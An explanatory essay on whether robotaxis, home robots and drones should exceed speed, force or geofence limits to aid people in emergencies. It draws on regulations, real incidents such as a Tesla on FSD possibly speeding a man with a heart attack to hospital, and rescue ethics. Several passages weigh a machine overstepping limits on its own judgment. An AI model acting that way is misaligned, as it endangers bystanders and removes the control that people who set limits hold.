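# When embodied AI should break its operating limits to give emergency aid

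## What limits does an embodied AI work within, and what would it mean to break one to help someone?

Robots, automated vehicles and drones that move among people work within operating limits: a top speed, a maximum force for an arm, or a mapped boundary the machine may not cross. Lawmakers, standards bodies, makers and operators set these limits to keep the machines from hurting anyone. In an emergency, a limit can prevent a machine from helping someone. One response would be a rescue exception, a stated condition under which a machine may exceed a named operating limit to aid a person in danger. Whether any machine should have one depends a good deal on the machine, the limit and the emergency, so it helps to consider particular cases. The three that follow are invented.

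A robotaxi is carrying one passenger across a city at night when she says she has crushing chest pain. The nearest emergency department is nine minutes away at the posted speeds and a few streets outside the area where the company is allowed to run its cars. The roads are nearly empty.

A home robot with two arms, bought to fold laundry and load the dishwasher, finds its owner on the kitchen floor. He does not answer. The maker has capped how hard the arms may press on a person, and the cap is far too low for chest compressions and probably too low for rolling him onto his side.

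A delivery drone is flying home empty along a lake shore when its camera picks up a swimmer going under, 200 metres out. A lifeguard on the beach has a float that the drone could carry. But the drone's permitted area ends at the waterline, because the town keeps drones away from bathers.

### What "embodied AI" covers

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use the term for AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place it where two older categories overlap. A classical factory robot has a body but little autonomy; a chatbot can reason and plan but has nothing to lift with. They also admit that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics, and its edges are blurry. (A drone that only follows waypoints is closer to the factory robot.)

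To rescue someone, a machine must be able to detect that the person is in trouble and be strong, fast or mobile enough to help. A welding arm that repeats one path has the strength but no way to detect an emergency. Perlo and colleagues point out that embodied systems can also hit, cut and bump people, and a home robot would use the same motors to lift things as it would when bumping into someone.

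### Speed, force and area

On public roads, legislatures and road authorities set speed limits to protect everyone on or beside the road. The law has traditionally restricted the driver rather than the car, which is why most cars can go much faster than any sign allows. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with "compliance through architecture", where the law makes the manufacturer build the limit into the vehicle. Its example is the British moped, whose legal definition has included a maximum design speed since 1977. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under defined conditions. It blurs the division between driver and car, because the firm that builds the machine now also writes the software that drives it. Regulators can also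 set limits for a particular firm. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, an April 2026 release from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a power to restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it.

Force limits matter mostly for robots that work within reach of people. Power and force limiting means designing or controlling a robot so that its contact with a person stays below force and pressure values set by standards and by the maker. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the international safety standard for industrial robots, lists among the latest changes a method for testing the maximum force of some robots and new requirements for robots that share a task with people. The standard does not apply to robots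 in healthcare or consumer service, such as a robot in a home kitchen, though its principles can carry over.

People often confuse two kinds of limit on area, the operational design domain (ODD) and the geofence. An ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Because it covers more than location, heavy rain can put a car outside its ODD even if the car hasn't moved. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle, robot or drone may not cross, or that marks an area it must leave when told to. The manufacturer normally defines the ODD. According to guidance from the University of York, developers may have to narrow the conditions they first chose if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough in them. A car may well drive safely outside its ODD, but nobody has shown that it will.

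Several parties can set a geofence. Aviation authorities and local governments close areas to drones, and the drone's maker or operator enters the boundary in its software. Emergency officials can also set one at short notice. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message. That limit exists to help rescuers, and a robotaxi that ignored it to try to help would probably get in their way.

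When a machine exceeds a limit, the people whom that limit protects bear the risk. The force cap protects the man on the kitchen floor, so if the robot exceeds it to help him, the possible harm and the possible benefit both fall on him. The speed limit protects pedestrians and other drivers as well as the passenger, so speeding to the hospital puts them at greater risk for her benefit. The waterline boundary protects both the drowning swimmer and the children splashing near the shore, so a drone that crosses it to help the swimmer could endanger the children too.

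### What happens at the edge of the limits

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue, it normally enters a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a text proposed for United Nations guidance on this point. The text expects the vehicle to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot as possible examples. (The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).)

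The "risk" in "minimal risk condition" is narrower than it sounds. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in its January draft, gives the purpose of this stopped state as reducing the risk of a crash. A robotaxi parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on meets that definition even if its passenger's heart is failing. Unless an ambulance is coming, stopping there might be close to the worst available outcome for her.

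A remote operator is a person elsewhere who can advise, authorise or instruct a machine over a communication link. The term covers people with different powers. The California draft separates a remote assistant, who can give the vehicle advice or a new goal, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's best-practice document, likewise describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. A remote assistant could therefore send the robotaxi to a hospital inside its operating area, but could not drive it there.

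### Limits the planner could relax, and limits it could not

Some limits are harder for an embodied AI to break than others, depending on where in the machine its designers put them. Designers build some into the planning software, which selects the next manoeuvre and could in principle override them. A separate safety controller enforces others by stopping the machine, whatever manoeuvre the planner has selected.

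Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, built a small example of a planner-level limit. Their software represents a car stuck behind an unloading truck on a road with a continuous centre line. It marks crossing the line as illegal but proposes it anyway once the vehicle ahead has stopped, the opposite lane is clear, and the car has waited long enough. (The program encodes the end of the wait as a change in the driver's emotion from "Relaxed" to "Nervous".) The purpose was to keep traffic moving, not to rescue anyone, but the example shows that adding one rule can make a planner-level limit conditional. Getting reliable facts into that rule is much harder, and Morignot and Nashashibi assumed that perception would supply them.

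A safety controller works differently. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Siemens, where a two-legged robot moves small cubes inside a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain across the open side. When anything breaks the beam, a fail-safe controller outside the robot sends a stop command by radio, and the robot must stand still until a person acknowledges a reset. The robot also has its own obstacle stop, based on laser ranging, but Ding and colleagues left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable or independent it was.

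If a worker collapsed across that light curtain, his fall would stop the robot, and it would stay stopped until somebody reset it, even if it could have helped him. The controller has no input for "this person needs help", and its simplicity is a large part of why engineers can certify it. Switching a robot off can also be unsafe. Ding and colleagues stress that a walking humanoid falls over without power, so its safe state is to stay upright and balanced, which depends on its own uncertified control software. This matters in the kitchen case if the home robot has legs and is leaning over the man when it is switched off.

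Many machines have both software and physical limits. The robot arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), which assembles a block puzzle, has software margins that keep its joints 5 to 10 degrees short of their limits. A programmer could change these margins by editing a number. The arm also has a physical button that cuts the power in case the program is wrong.

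The robotaxi's trip to the hospital would run into a soft limit, traffic law, and a hard one, its operational design domain (ODD). California requires manufacturers to certify that their systems comply with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users, which leaves room for a planner that sometimes breaks a traffic rule. The ODD requirement has no such exception, and manufacturers must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its ODD. So the robotaxi might be able to exceed the speed limit on the way, but it could not drive the last few streets to the hospital because they are outside its ODD.

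Designers who allow a hard limit to be changed tend to put a person in charge of the change. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of what factories should require of AI-driven robots, calls for safety mechanisms that are independent of the system choosing the actions, and it reserves overrides for operators whose identity the machine has verified. Similarly, according to ANSI, the industrial robot standard provides for reduced-speed and high-speed manual modes, and a key or an access code can restrict use of the selector that switches between them. Neither arrangement is meant for kitchen emergencies, but both show that a machine can have a higher limit available without being allowed to switch to it on its own.

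### Three neighbouring problems

Writers on machines that break rules often discuss cases other than rescue, and arguments that work for one kind of case may fail for another.

A car may break a rule to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line to miss a cyclist. California's safety clause most naturally covers this kind of case, though its wording might cover others. The car is part of the danger, and the manoeuvre takes seconds. The passenger with chest pain, by contrast, was in danger before the car did anything, and speeding to help her would put other people at risk for minutes.

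A car may also break a traffic rule to make way for an ambulance. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether an automated vehicle should mount the pavement or cross a white line to let an emergency vehicle through, according to PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions open consultation into new rules for UK’s self-driving future*. Their official summary includes a separate question about whether automated vehicles should ever exceed speed limits. In the ambulance case, trained people are already carrying out the rescue in a vehicle that the law exempts from some traffic rules, and the car only has to get out of the way.

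A machine may also refuse a user's order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) models this on the guide dog, which trainers teach to ignore a command to cross when crossing is unsafe. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) is closer to the robotaxi case. It compares a passenger who orders an illegal U-turn to get to a hospital with one who gives the same order merely to arrive sooner. Both works are about when a machine should disobey a person. A rescue exception concerns whether the machine may exceed the limit at all, a question that remains when nobody has given an order, as with the man on the kitchen floor.

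What remains is the subject proper: exceeding an operating limit in order to aid someone who is already in danger.

### What the machine can do within its limits

A machine can usually help without breaking its limits. It can call the emergency services and give an exact location, which a frightened caller may be unable to do. California already requires a driverless car to have a link that reports its location and status, and a passenger service must have two-way communication for problems that endanger the people on board. A machine can also stay with the person, keep a camera on them and report any change. It can give instructions, or relay a dispatcher's, to people nearby. It can fetch a defibrillator or a phone, and unlock doors so that paramedics do not have to break in.

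The robotaxi can also lawfully drive to a hospital inside its area or to a point where an ambulance can meet it. Since July 2026, California has required manufacturers of most driverless cars to have remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. In any of the three cases, the machine can ask whoever set the limit to lift it. If the town opens the bathing area to the drone for five minutes, the drone can fly in without breaking its limit.

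A rescue exception should be compared with the best of these options, because almost any exception looks good compared with doing nothing. If the lawful drive takes nine minutes and a fast one seven, speeding saves the passenger two minutes, and those two minutes have to justify the added danger to everyone else. If an ambulance can meet the car after five minutes, speeding to the hospital gains her nothing and may delay her treatment. In the kitchen, a neighbour guided by a dispatcher over the robot's speaker may do better compressions than the robot would, but at three in the morning there may be no neighbour available. The swimmer is the hardest of the three to help lawfully. The drone can hover at the waterline and guide the lifeguard from above, but he still has 200 metres to swim, and a request to open the area helps only if somebody answers it within about a minute.

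## What do today's machines do when someone needs urgent help?

The woman with chest pain is fictional, but people have given birth, fainted and had heart attacks in cars that were steering themselves. In most of these cases, the car stayed within its operating limits and a person made the important decisions. A Tesla in Georgia may be an exception. An aircraft that landed itself in Colorado is a useful comparison because its engineers had planned for such an emergency years earlier.

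### When a robotaxi passenger falls ill

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a guide for police, firefighters and paramedics who deal with its cars. The *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) covers collisions, battery fires and towing, and specifies which parts of the frame rescuers must not cut. After a collision, the car brakes to a full stop and alerts Waymo's staff, who call 911 if necessary. The guide has no procedure for a passenger who falls ill while the car is running normally, perhaps because paramedics mostly need to know how to get into the car, not what Waymo's staff did before they arrived.

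Waymo's help pages and statements to reporters explain most of the missing steps, which usually begin with the passenger. She can dial 911 or press a 911 button in the Waymo app that also alerts the company's support staff. Waymo lists this button under threats to personal security, but presumably a sick passenger can press it too. She can also ask support through the car's screen to call 911, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, puts an emergency button above the passenger, and whoever answers it contacts first responders if necessary, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

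A passenger who has passed out can't do any of this, so someone else has to notice. Remote staff can see her through the interior cameras and talk to her through the speakers. If she doesn't answer, company protocols often require them to call 911, even though most silent passengers turn out to be asleep.

The passenger also largely controls where the car goes. She can change the destination in the app or tell the car to pull over at any time, but only within the areas where Waymo runs its cars without a driver. The guide doesn't mention a faster driving mode for emergencies.

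If an ambulance meets the car on the way, the paramedics can keep it from driving off by opening a door, and Waymo's staff can unlock the doors remotely. Other companies' cars may need a different procedure. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, said a crew on a four-minute response has no time to look up which company's car it is dealing with, Transport Topics reported.

At least two women have given birth in Waymo cars, the first in Phoenix. The second was on her way to a San Francisco hospital on 8 December 2025 when Waymo's support team detected "unusual activity" in the car. They called her, found out what was happening and alerted 911 while the car kept driving, according to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the car got to the hospital before emergency services reached the car, and that Waymo would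 not explain how it knew something was wrong.

No report of the San Francisco birth suggests that the car exceeded a limit. It was already going to the right place, so the only real decision was whether to carry on or stop and wait. Carrying on at an ordinary speed was quicker than waiting for the ambulance.

In another San Francisco case, an operating limit did keep passengers in danger. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo and screamed at the three people inside for about six minutes. Support staff told them to stay put, and nobody took control of the car remotely. It drove away only when the attacker stepped back far enough for its sensors to register a clear path, according to San Francisco Download's *What Happens When Your Waymo Gets Attacked?* (2026). Many human drivers would have edged forward, but the rule that kept the car still also protects people who step in front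 of it for innocent reasons, and the car could not compare the danger to its passengers with the danger to the attacker.

### Tesla drivers who reached hospital under driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but it is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, so a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. A driver who has a heart attack needs medical help and is also less able to provide the supervision that FSD requires to operate safely.

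The best-documented case happened on 15 November 2025. John Brandt, 55, was travelling from Atlanta towards Birmingham, Alabama, with FSD switched on when he developed severe chest pain. At about 3:50 in the morning he phoned his son Jack, 19. A local uncle suggested Tanner Medical Center in Carrollton, Georgia. Jack was an authorised user of the car, so he could change its destination through Tesla's app. The car had just passed the Carrollton exit, so it took the next one, turned round and drove to the emergency entrance, where staff were waiting because the family had called ahead. Brandt had three arteries that needed immediate treatment, and he survived.

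The hospital's own account, Tanner Health's *A Second Chance on the Highway*, confirms the date, the names, the heart attack and the remote change of destination. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) gives the same outline. The details of the route come from a post by Jack Brandt, which Krajekian quotes at length in *A 2026 Tesla Model Y on FSD Kept Driving*. Some retellings are careless about places. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Helped Save a Driver’s Life* (2026) says the car turned round and headed for downtown Atlanta, and Marsh's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving unbelievably helped save a Georgia man’s life* (2026) places Carrollton in Texas.

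The family diagnosed the heart attack and decided where to go, both by phone. As Krajekian points out, the car did neither, so its role was smaller than the headlines suggest.

The car may have exceeded the speed limit. Jack wrote that his father managed to switch it to the "Mad Max" driving profile to get there faster. Tesla's release notes, quoted by Electrek, describe this profile as having higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than "Hurry", and The Autopian reports that it can break speeding laws. A screenshot in Asia Business Daily's *A case of a heart attack victim guided to the hospital* shows the car doing 73 mph with about 9.4 miles to go. None of these accounts gives the posted limit on that stretch or makes clear whether Brandt had changed the profile by then.

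Any driver with the same software could have picked the Mad Max profile, emergency or not, so even if the car was speeding, it was not using a rescue exception. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into the profile a month earlier after reports of routine speeding, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER* (2026).

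The car departed more clearly from Tesla's own requirement that the driver supervise. It kept driving even though Brandt could barely stay conscious. Its monitoring system may still have registered him as attentive, since he could talk on the phone and change a setting. Because the car kept going, Brandt reached hospital, but other people on the interstate were sharing it with a fast car that nobody could reliably correct.

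Nobody involved recommends doing the same. In a disclaimer on its own account of the rescue, Tesla tells drivers with heart attack symptoms to pull over, stop and call 911. The hospital's chief of interventional cardiology also advises calling 911, because an ambulance crew can start treatment on the way. Jack Brandt has given the same advice.

It is hard to settle whether pulling over to wait for an ambulance would have been better that night. Jack reports that doctors told the family his father would have died if he had done so. Tesla says only that physicians confirmed the rerouting "likely helped save the man's life". The hospital's article doesn't compare the two options. EVXL dates the screenshot to 4:31, 41 minutes after the phone call, when the car was still more than nine miles away. Asia Business Daily says only that it was around four. If the later time is right, an ambulance might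 well have reached Jack's father sooner, though it might not have on a dark stretch of rural interstate. The answer depends on the local ambulance response time, which none of the accounts includes.

A Cybertruck owner, Rishi Vohra, described nearly the opposite behaviour in February 2026. Vohra passed out on a freeway while talking to his wife on the phone. By his account in Teslarati, the truck detected that he had lost consciousness, slowed down, put on its hazard lights and pulled onto the shoulder. His wife used a location-sharing app to alert the emergency services, who found him in about five minutes. Particle.news' *Tesla Owner Says FSD Pulled Over, Then Drove Him to ER* reports that the truck drove him to an emergency room only after they had attended to him, and notes that nobody has verified the story. If the story is true, the truck exceeded no limit and did what a cautious designer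 would want. Stopping worked out well partly because his wife already knew something was wrong and could see where he was.

Morris (2016) reported that a driver in distress used Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, for most of a trip to hospital. Autopilot was really suited only to highways, so he had to drive the last stretch himself in considerable pain. In April 2024, MaxPaul Franklin, a producer in North Carolina, got into his Tesla with a dangerously high blood glucose level after his insulin pump malfunctioned, and switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to The Driven's *Autonomous EV saves man* (2024). The car took him 13 miles to an emergency room, according to EVXL, which mentions no speeding.

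These stories are a poor basis for estimating how often driver assistance saves a sick driver, because survivors tell them and Tesla has good reason to pass them on. Jack Brandt's post went viral about a week before Tesla stopped selling FSD outright and moved to subscriptions, and EVXL calls such stories the strongest marketing the company could ask for. When a driver faints and the car crashes, the police may record an ordinary crash, and a driver who dies on the way to hospital may be recorded as an ordinary heart attack.

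Crash records also don't show how drivers usually fare when they fall ill with FSD on. Fortune (2026) reports more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and in early 2026 NHTSA was investigating 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights. These figures are a reason not to trust the system with an unconscious driver at high speed. Finding out how ill drivers usually fare would require counting everyone who fell ill with FSD on, including those who died.

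### An aircraft that lands itself

The electronics company Garmin designed its Autoland system for this kind of emergency. It flies and lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine. Someone on board can activate it. It also activates itself if the pilot stops responding, for example from lack of oxygen, according to a passage from the pilots' association AOPA, reposted by skybrian (2025) in *King Air autolands in Colorado*. Once active, it chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway.

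Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure, at 23,000 feet according to the magazine Flying. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland switched itself on. They were conscious and could have switched it off, but they decided to leave it on and watch because flying conditions were difficult. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reported that the FAA had confirmed that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the emergency system was in use.

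Autoland's automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", but the aircraft's operator later stated that neither pilot was incapacitated, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The error hardly mattered, because when Autoland takes over without good reason, it usually leads to an unplanned landing and a fire service callout, and a pilot who is awake can cancel it. But a robotaxi that sped across a city because it wrongly classified its passenger as dying would endanger other people before anyone could correct it.

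None of the reports suggests that Autoland exceeded a limit. The FAA had approved it to take over from two conscious pilots under conditions that Garmin specified and tested beforehand, though it would be alarming if an ordinary autopilot did the same. A rescue exception would similarly need a defined trigger, a defined action, and a warning to everyone nearby. The warning is the hardest part to copy on the road. Air traffic controllers who hear an Autoland message can keep other aircraft away and have fire engines ready at the runway, but nobody can clear the city streets for a robotaxi's nine-minute drive.

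### Robotaxis in the way of rescuers

Cities have mostly complained that robotaxis get in the way when other people are trying to help. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to parts of San Francisco, and nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 of them by hand. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold, according to Machine Herald (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Transport Topics reported that some of the stranded cars blocked first responders.

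In June 2026 Texas announced rules that strengthen state oversight of robotaxi companies and require them to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders.

In July, NHTSA wrote to developers of automated driving systems, telling them that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones, and obstructing ambulances. It wanted the companies to present solutions at meetings by the end of that month. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, adds that emergency service leaders had told regulators the cars, Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding".

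More freedom to break rules would clearly not have stopped the cars that drove past flares and cones. They needed to recognise the markers and obey them, and more discretion would have given them another way to make a mistake.

The blackout is less clear-cut. Stopping is the usual minimal risk condition, but here it blocked the streets. Drivers are already supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign and take turns, and a car that could do so confidently would have kept moving without breaking any rules. Once the cars were stuck, the quickest remedy was a person at Waymo who answered the phone. Since July 2026 California has required companies to respond to emergency officials within 30 seconds. Companies may also need outside pressure to act. Firefighters who move stalled robotaxis are doing the company's work at public expense, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University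 of South Carolina, told reporters that a company loses much of its incentive to act when somebody else takes on the responsibility.

Discretion to break traffic rules might help a robotaxi that can make way for an ambulance only by crossing a solid line. Waymo's guide describes its cars as yielding "as appropriate" to emergency vehicles, but doesn't specify whether that includes crossing a solid line. A siren signals that kind of emergency, but a car deciding whether to speed for its own passenger would have to recognise the emergency itself or ask someone. Some of the cars in NHTSA's letter could not recognise an emergency scene even when it was marked with flares and cones, so there seems little reason to trust them to judge whether a passenger's chest pain is an emergency. A mistake in that judgement could also spread quickly, since cars in a fleet run much the same software, and the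 blackout stopped nearly 1,600 of them in one city.

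## Does a person in danger give a good enough reason to break a limit?

Most people who picture the woman with chest pain probably want her robotaxi to go faster. In his 1986 article "Bentham in a Box", the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen called this kind of reaction the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even when the same effort would save more people elsewhere. For example, people throw a rope to a drowning man without considering whether it could do more good elsewhere. Jonsen gave the impulse great moral weight but thought it tended to grow into a compulsion.

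Jonsen saw the rule of rescue, the urge to save an identifiable person whatever the cost, at work in a group assessing a life-saving technology. The group backed the technology even though the evidence suggested it was poor value for money. He noticed that people resist when somebody openly weighs up a particular treatment, but hardly anyone objects when a general budget leaves the same patients without it. An operating limit is more like the budget. Few people protest when an engineer caps a car's speed, though many would if a named passenger died on the way to hospital because of the cap.

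### How health services have used the rule

McKie and Richardson's *The rule of rescue* (2003) describes how the rule conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures the health gained for each unit of money spent. If a health service with a fixed budget pays for a very expensive rescue, it has less to spend on everyone else.

Australia uses the rule anyway, within narrow bounds. Its Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) recommends which medicines the government should subsidise. PBAC's *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* (2016) sets four conditions that must all be met: no other treatment exists in Australia, the disease is severe and likely to kill early, very few patients have it, and the medicine does enough good to count as a rescue. The committee considers the rule only when it would otherwise reject the medicine. A second medicine for the same disease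 can't qualify, because patients already have an alternative. Similar reasoning would rule out a robotaxi speeding to help someone when an ambulance is five minutes away.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) rejected the rule, even though its Citizens Council had recommended it as a mark of a humane society, according to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. NICE's *Our principles* explains that the institute "cannot apply" the rule because the needs of the whole population come first, including those of patients not yet identified.

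### The duty to help at modest cost

Philosophers have argued for a duty to rescue that doesn't depend on the emotional effect of seeing the victim. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. Singer's general principle is that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.

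T. M. Scanlon defends a milder duty in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that if someone can prevent something very bad, or relieve a person's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to. He also counts what the rescuer has given in earlier rescues, so the duty doesn't become unlimited.

Either argument would support a good deal of help from machines. The drone's owner might lose the drone in the lake, and a robotaxi company that diverts a car to meet an ambulance loses a fare or two. A company that refused such help because of the cost would be like a passer-by who refuses to attempt a rescue because it would ruin his trousers.

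It is much less clear that either argument supports exceeding a limit. The rescuer at the pond bears the whole burden of helping, whereas much of the risk of a fast drive to hospital would fall on pedestrians. Singer's definition of "sacrificing" includes causing something comparably bad to happen and doing something wrong in itself. He also gives no extra weight to nearness, so a neighbour's child ten yards away counts the same as a stranger ten thousand miles away. By that reasoning, a pedestrian three streets ahead whom the car's sensors haven't yet detected counts the same as the passenger on the company's camera.

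### The people a limit protects

Speed limits and geofences mostly protect statistical lives, meaning the lives of people in a population who are expected to die without that protection but can't be identified in advance. If a speed limit spares three pedestrians a year in some city, those three never find out. A fleet that broke the limit whenever a passenger was visibly in danger could therefore kill more people than it saved, and nobody would notice without checking the figures.

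Several ethicists deny that the visible victim has a stronger claim. Tony Hope, of the University of Oxford, considered six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority and rejected them all. McKie and Richardson argue that it is unfair to discriminate between people on morally irrelevant grounds, and that being identifiable seems to be one. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, adds that sympathy is an arbitrary guide because people feel it more easily for a nice-looking mother of two than for an unemployed patient with few friends. A remote operator watching passengers on a screen would presumably have the same bias.

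A robot that may exceed its force cap to help the man on the kitchen floor could also injure people who don't need help. The maker sells the same robot to thousands of households, and in some of them the person on the floor will be asleep or doing yoga. If the robot presses hard on their chests too, it will break some of their ribs. The man's case looks like an exception because the cap protects the same person who needs help, but the cap also protects these other people.

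One reply is that a rescue does good beyond the life it saves. McKie and Richardson think a utilitarian could defend the rule because rescues strengthen people's belief that their community places great value on life. Verweij makes a related argument from solidarity. In 2010 an accident in the Copiapó mine in Chile trapped 33 miners 700 metres underground, and rescuers spent 69 days and between $10 million and $20 million getting them all out. Even if the same money would have saved more lives through safety work in other mines, a government that stopped digging for that reason would have abandoned people whom the whole community was supporting.

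This argument is hard to transfer to a robotaxi. Solidarity in Verweij's sense involves people sharing one another's burdens, and a car following a rule an engineer wrote two years earlier doesn't do that. He doesn't think the argument justifies the rule of rescue even in public health care, where decisions should be fair to patients who have no community behind them. The company can show concern in other ways, by having someone talk to the passenger and sending an ambulance to meet her. Letting the car speed could also alarm the public rather than reassure it if the car killed a child, who would then be an identifiable victim just as the passenger is.

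The other reply comes from Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. This seems to favor the passenger, because she could lose her life while each pedestrian on the route faces only a tiny extra risk.

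Whether contractualism supports the passenger depends on whether the pedestrians' objections are judged before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Ex ante, each pedestrian can object only to a small risk. Ex post, one pedestrian is dead and has as strong a complaint as the passenger would. Verweij points out that contractualists can let numbers count when complaints are equally strong. So if keeping the limit saves more people than breaking it would, ex post contractualism supports keeping it.

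But the ex post version would forbid too much. Aircraft occasionally crash on people, and a person hit by one has a stronger objection to air travel than any holidaymaker has to staying at home. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that principles that truly avoid adding up different people's claims would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Driving at the speed limit also kills people, so on this approach robotaxis would be hard to justify even without a rescue exception.

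### When a designer decides in advance

The philosopher Johann Frick developed ex ante contractualism as an alternative. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
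- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know.

Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to any one child and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, but the doctors can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child at the time. They couldn't say the same of Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 named children. The ex post approach favours Vaccine 1, because somebody is practically certain to die under either of the others.

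An engineer writing a rescue exception is in roughly the same position as a doctor considering Vaccine 2. Nobody is ill yet, and nobody knows who will be in the car and who will be crossing the road. Most people will do both at some point. Verweij argues similarly that if officials set a health budget in advance and reason ex ante, they give special priority only to patients who are already ill and none to someone who falls ill a week later, which he finds arbitrary. At the design stage no passenger is ill, so the rule of rescue gives the engineer no reason to favour passengers over pedestrians, and the exception has to be justified by its effect on everyone's chances.

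This example uses figures invented for easy arithmetic rather than realism. A city has a million residents, who all ride in robotaxis equally often and walk the streets equally often. Each year 1,000 passengers have a life-threatening emergency on board, and driving fast saves one in 200 of them, or five people. Each fast trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody outside the car. The cars also drive just as fast for false alarms, when they treat a harmless situation as an emergency.

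If there are nine false alarms for every real emergency, the fleet makes 10,000 fast trips a year and kills one person. The exception then gives each resident a five-in-a-million chance of surviving an otherwise fatal emergency and a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a speeding car, so everyone has reason to want it. If there are 99 false alarms for every real emergency, the fleet makes 100,000 fast trips a year and kills ten people while saving five, so everyone has reason to reject the exception.

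The exception saves lives overall only if *s* > (1 + *k*) × *d*, where *s* is the chance that speed saves a passenger in a real emergency, *k* is the number of false alarms per real emergency, and *d* is the chance that a fast trip kills someone else. With these figures, the exception breaks even at 49 false alarms per real emergency.

The decision looks different when only one trip is considered. In the fleet with 99 false alarms for every real emergency, a passenger flagged as ill has a 1 in 100 chance of being ill, so speeding has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving her life. If a thousand people are on or near the route, each takes on a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. Her claim is 500 times as strong as any of theirs, so someone who compares individuals one at a time will conclude that the car should speed. But the same reasoning applies to all 100,000 trips in the year, and if the cars speed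 on every one, the fleet kills twice as many people as it saves.

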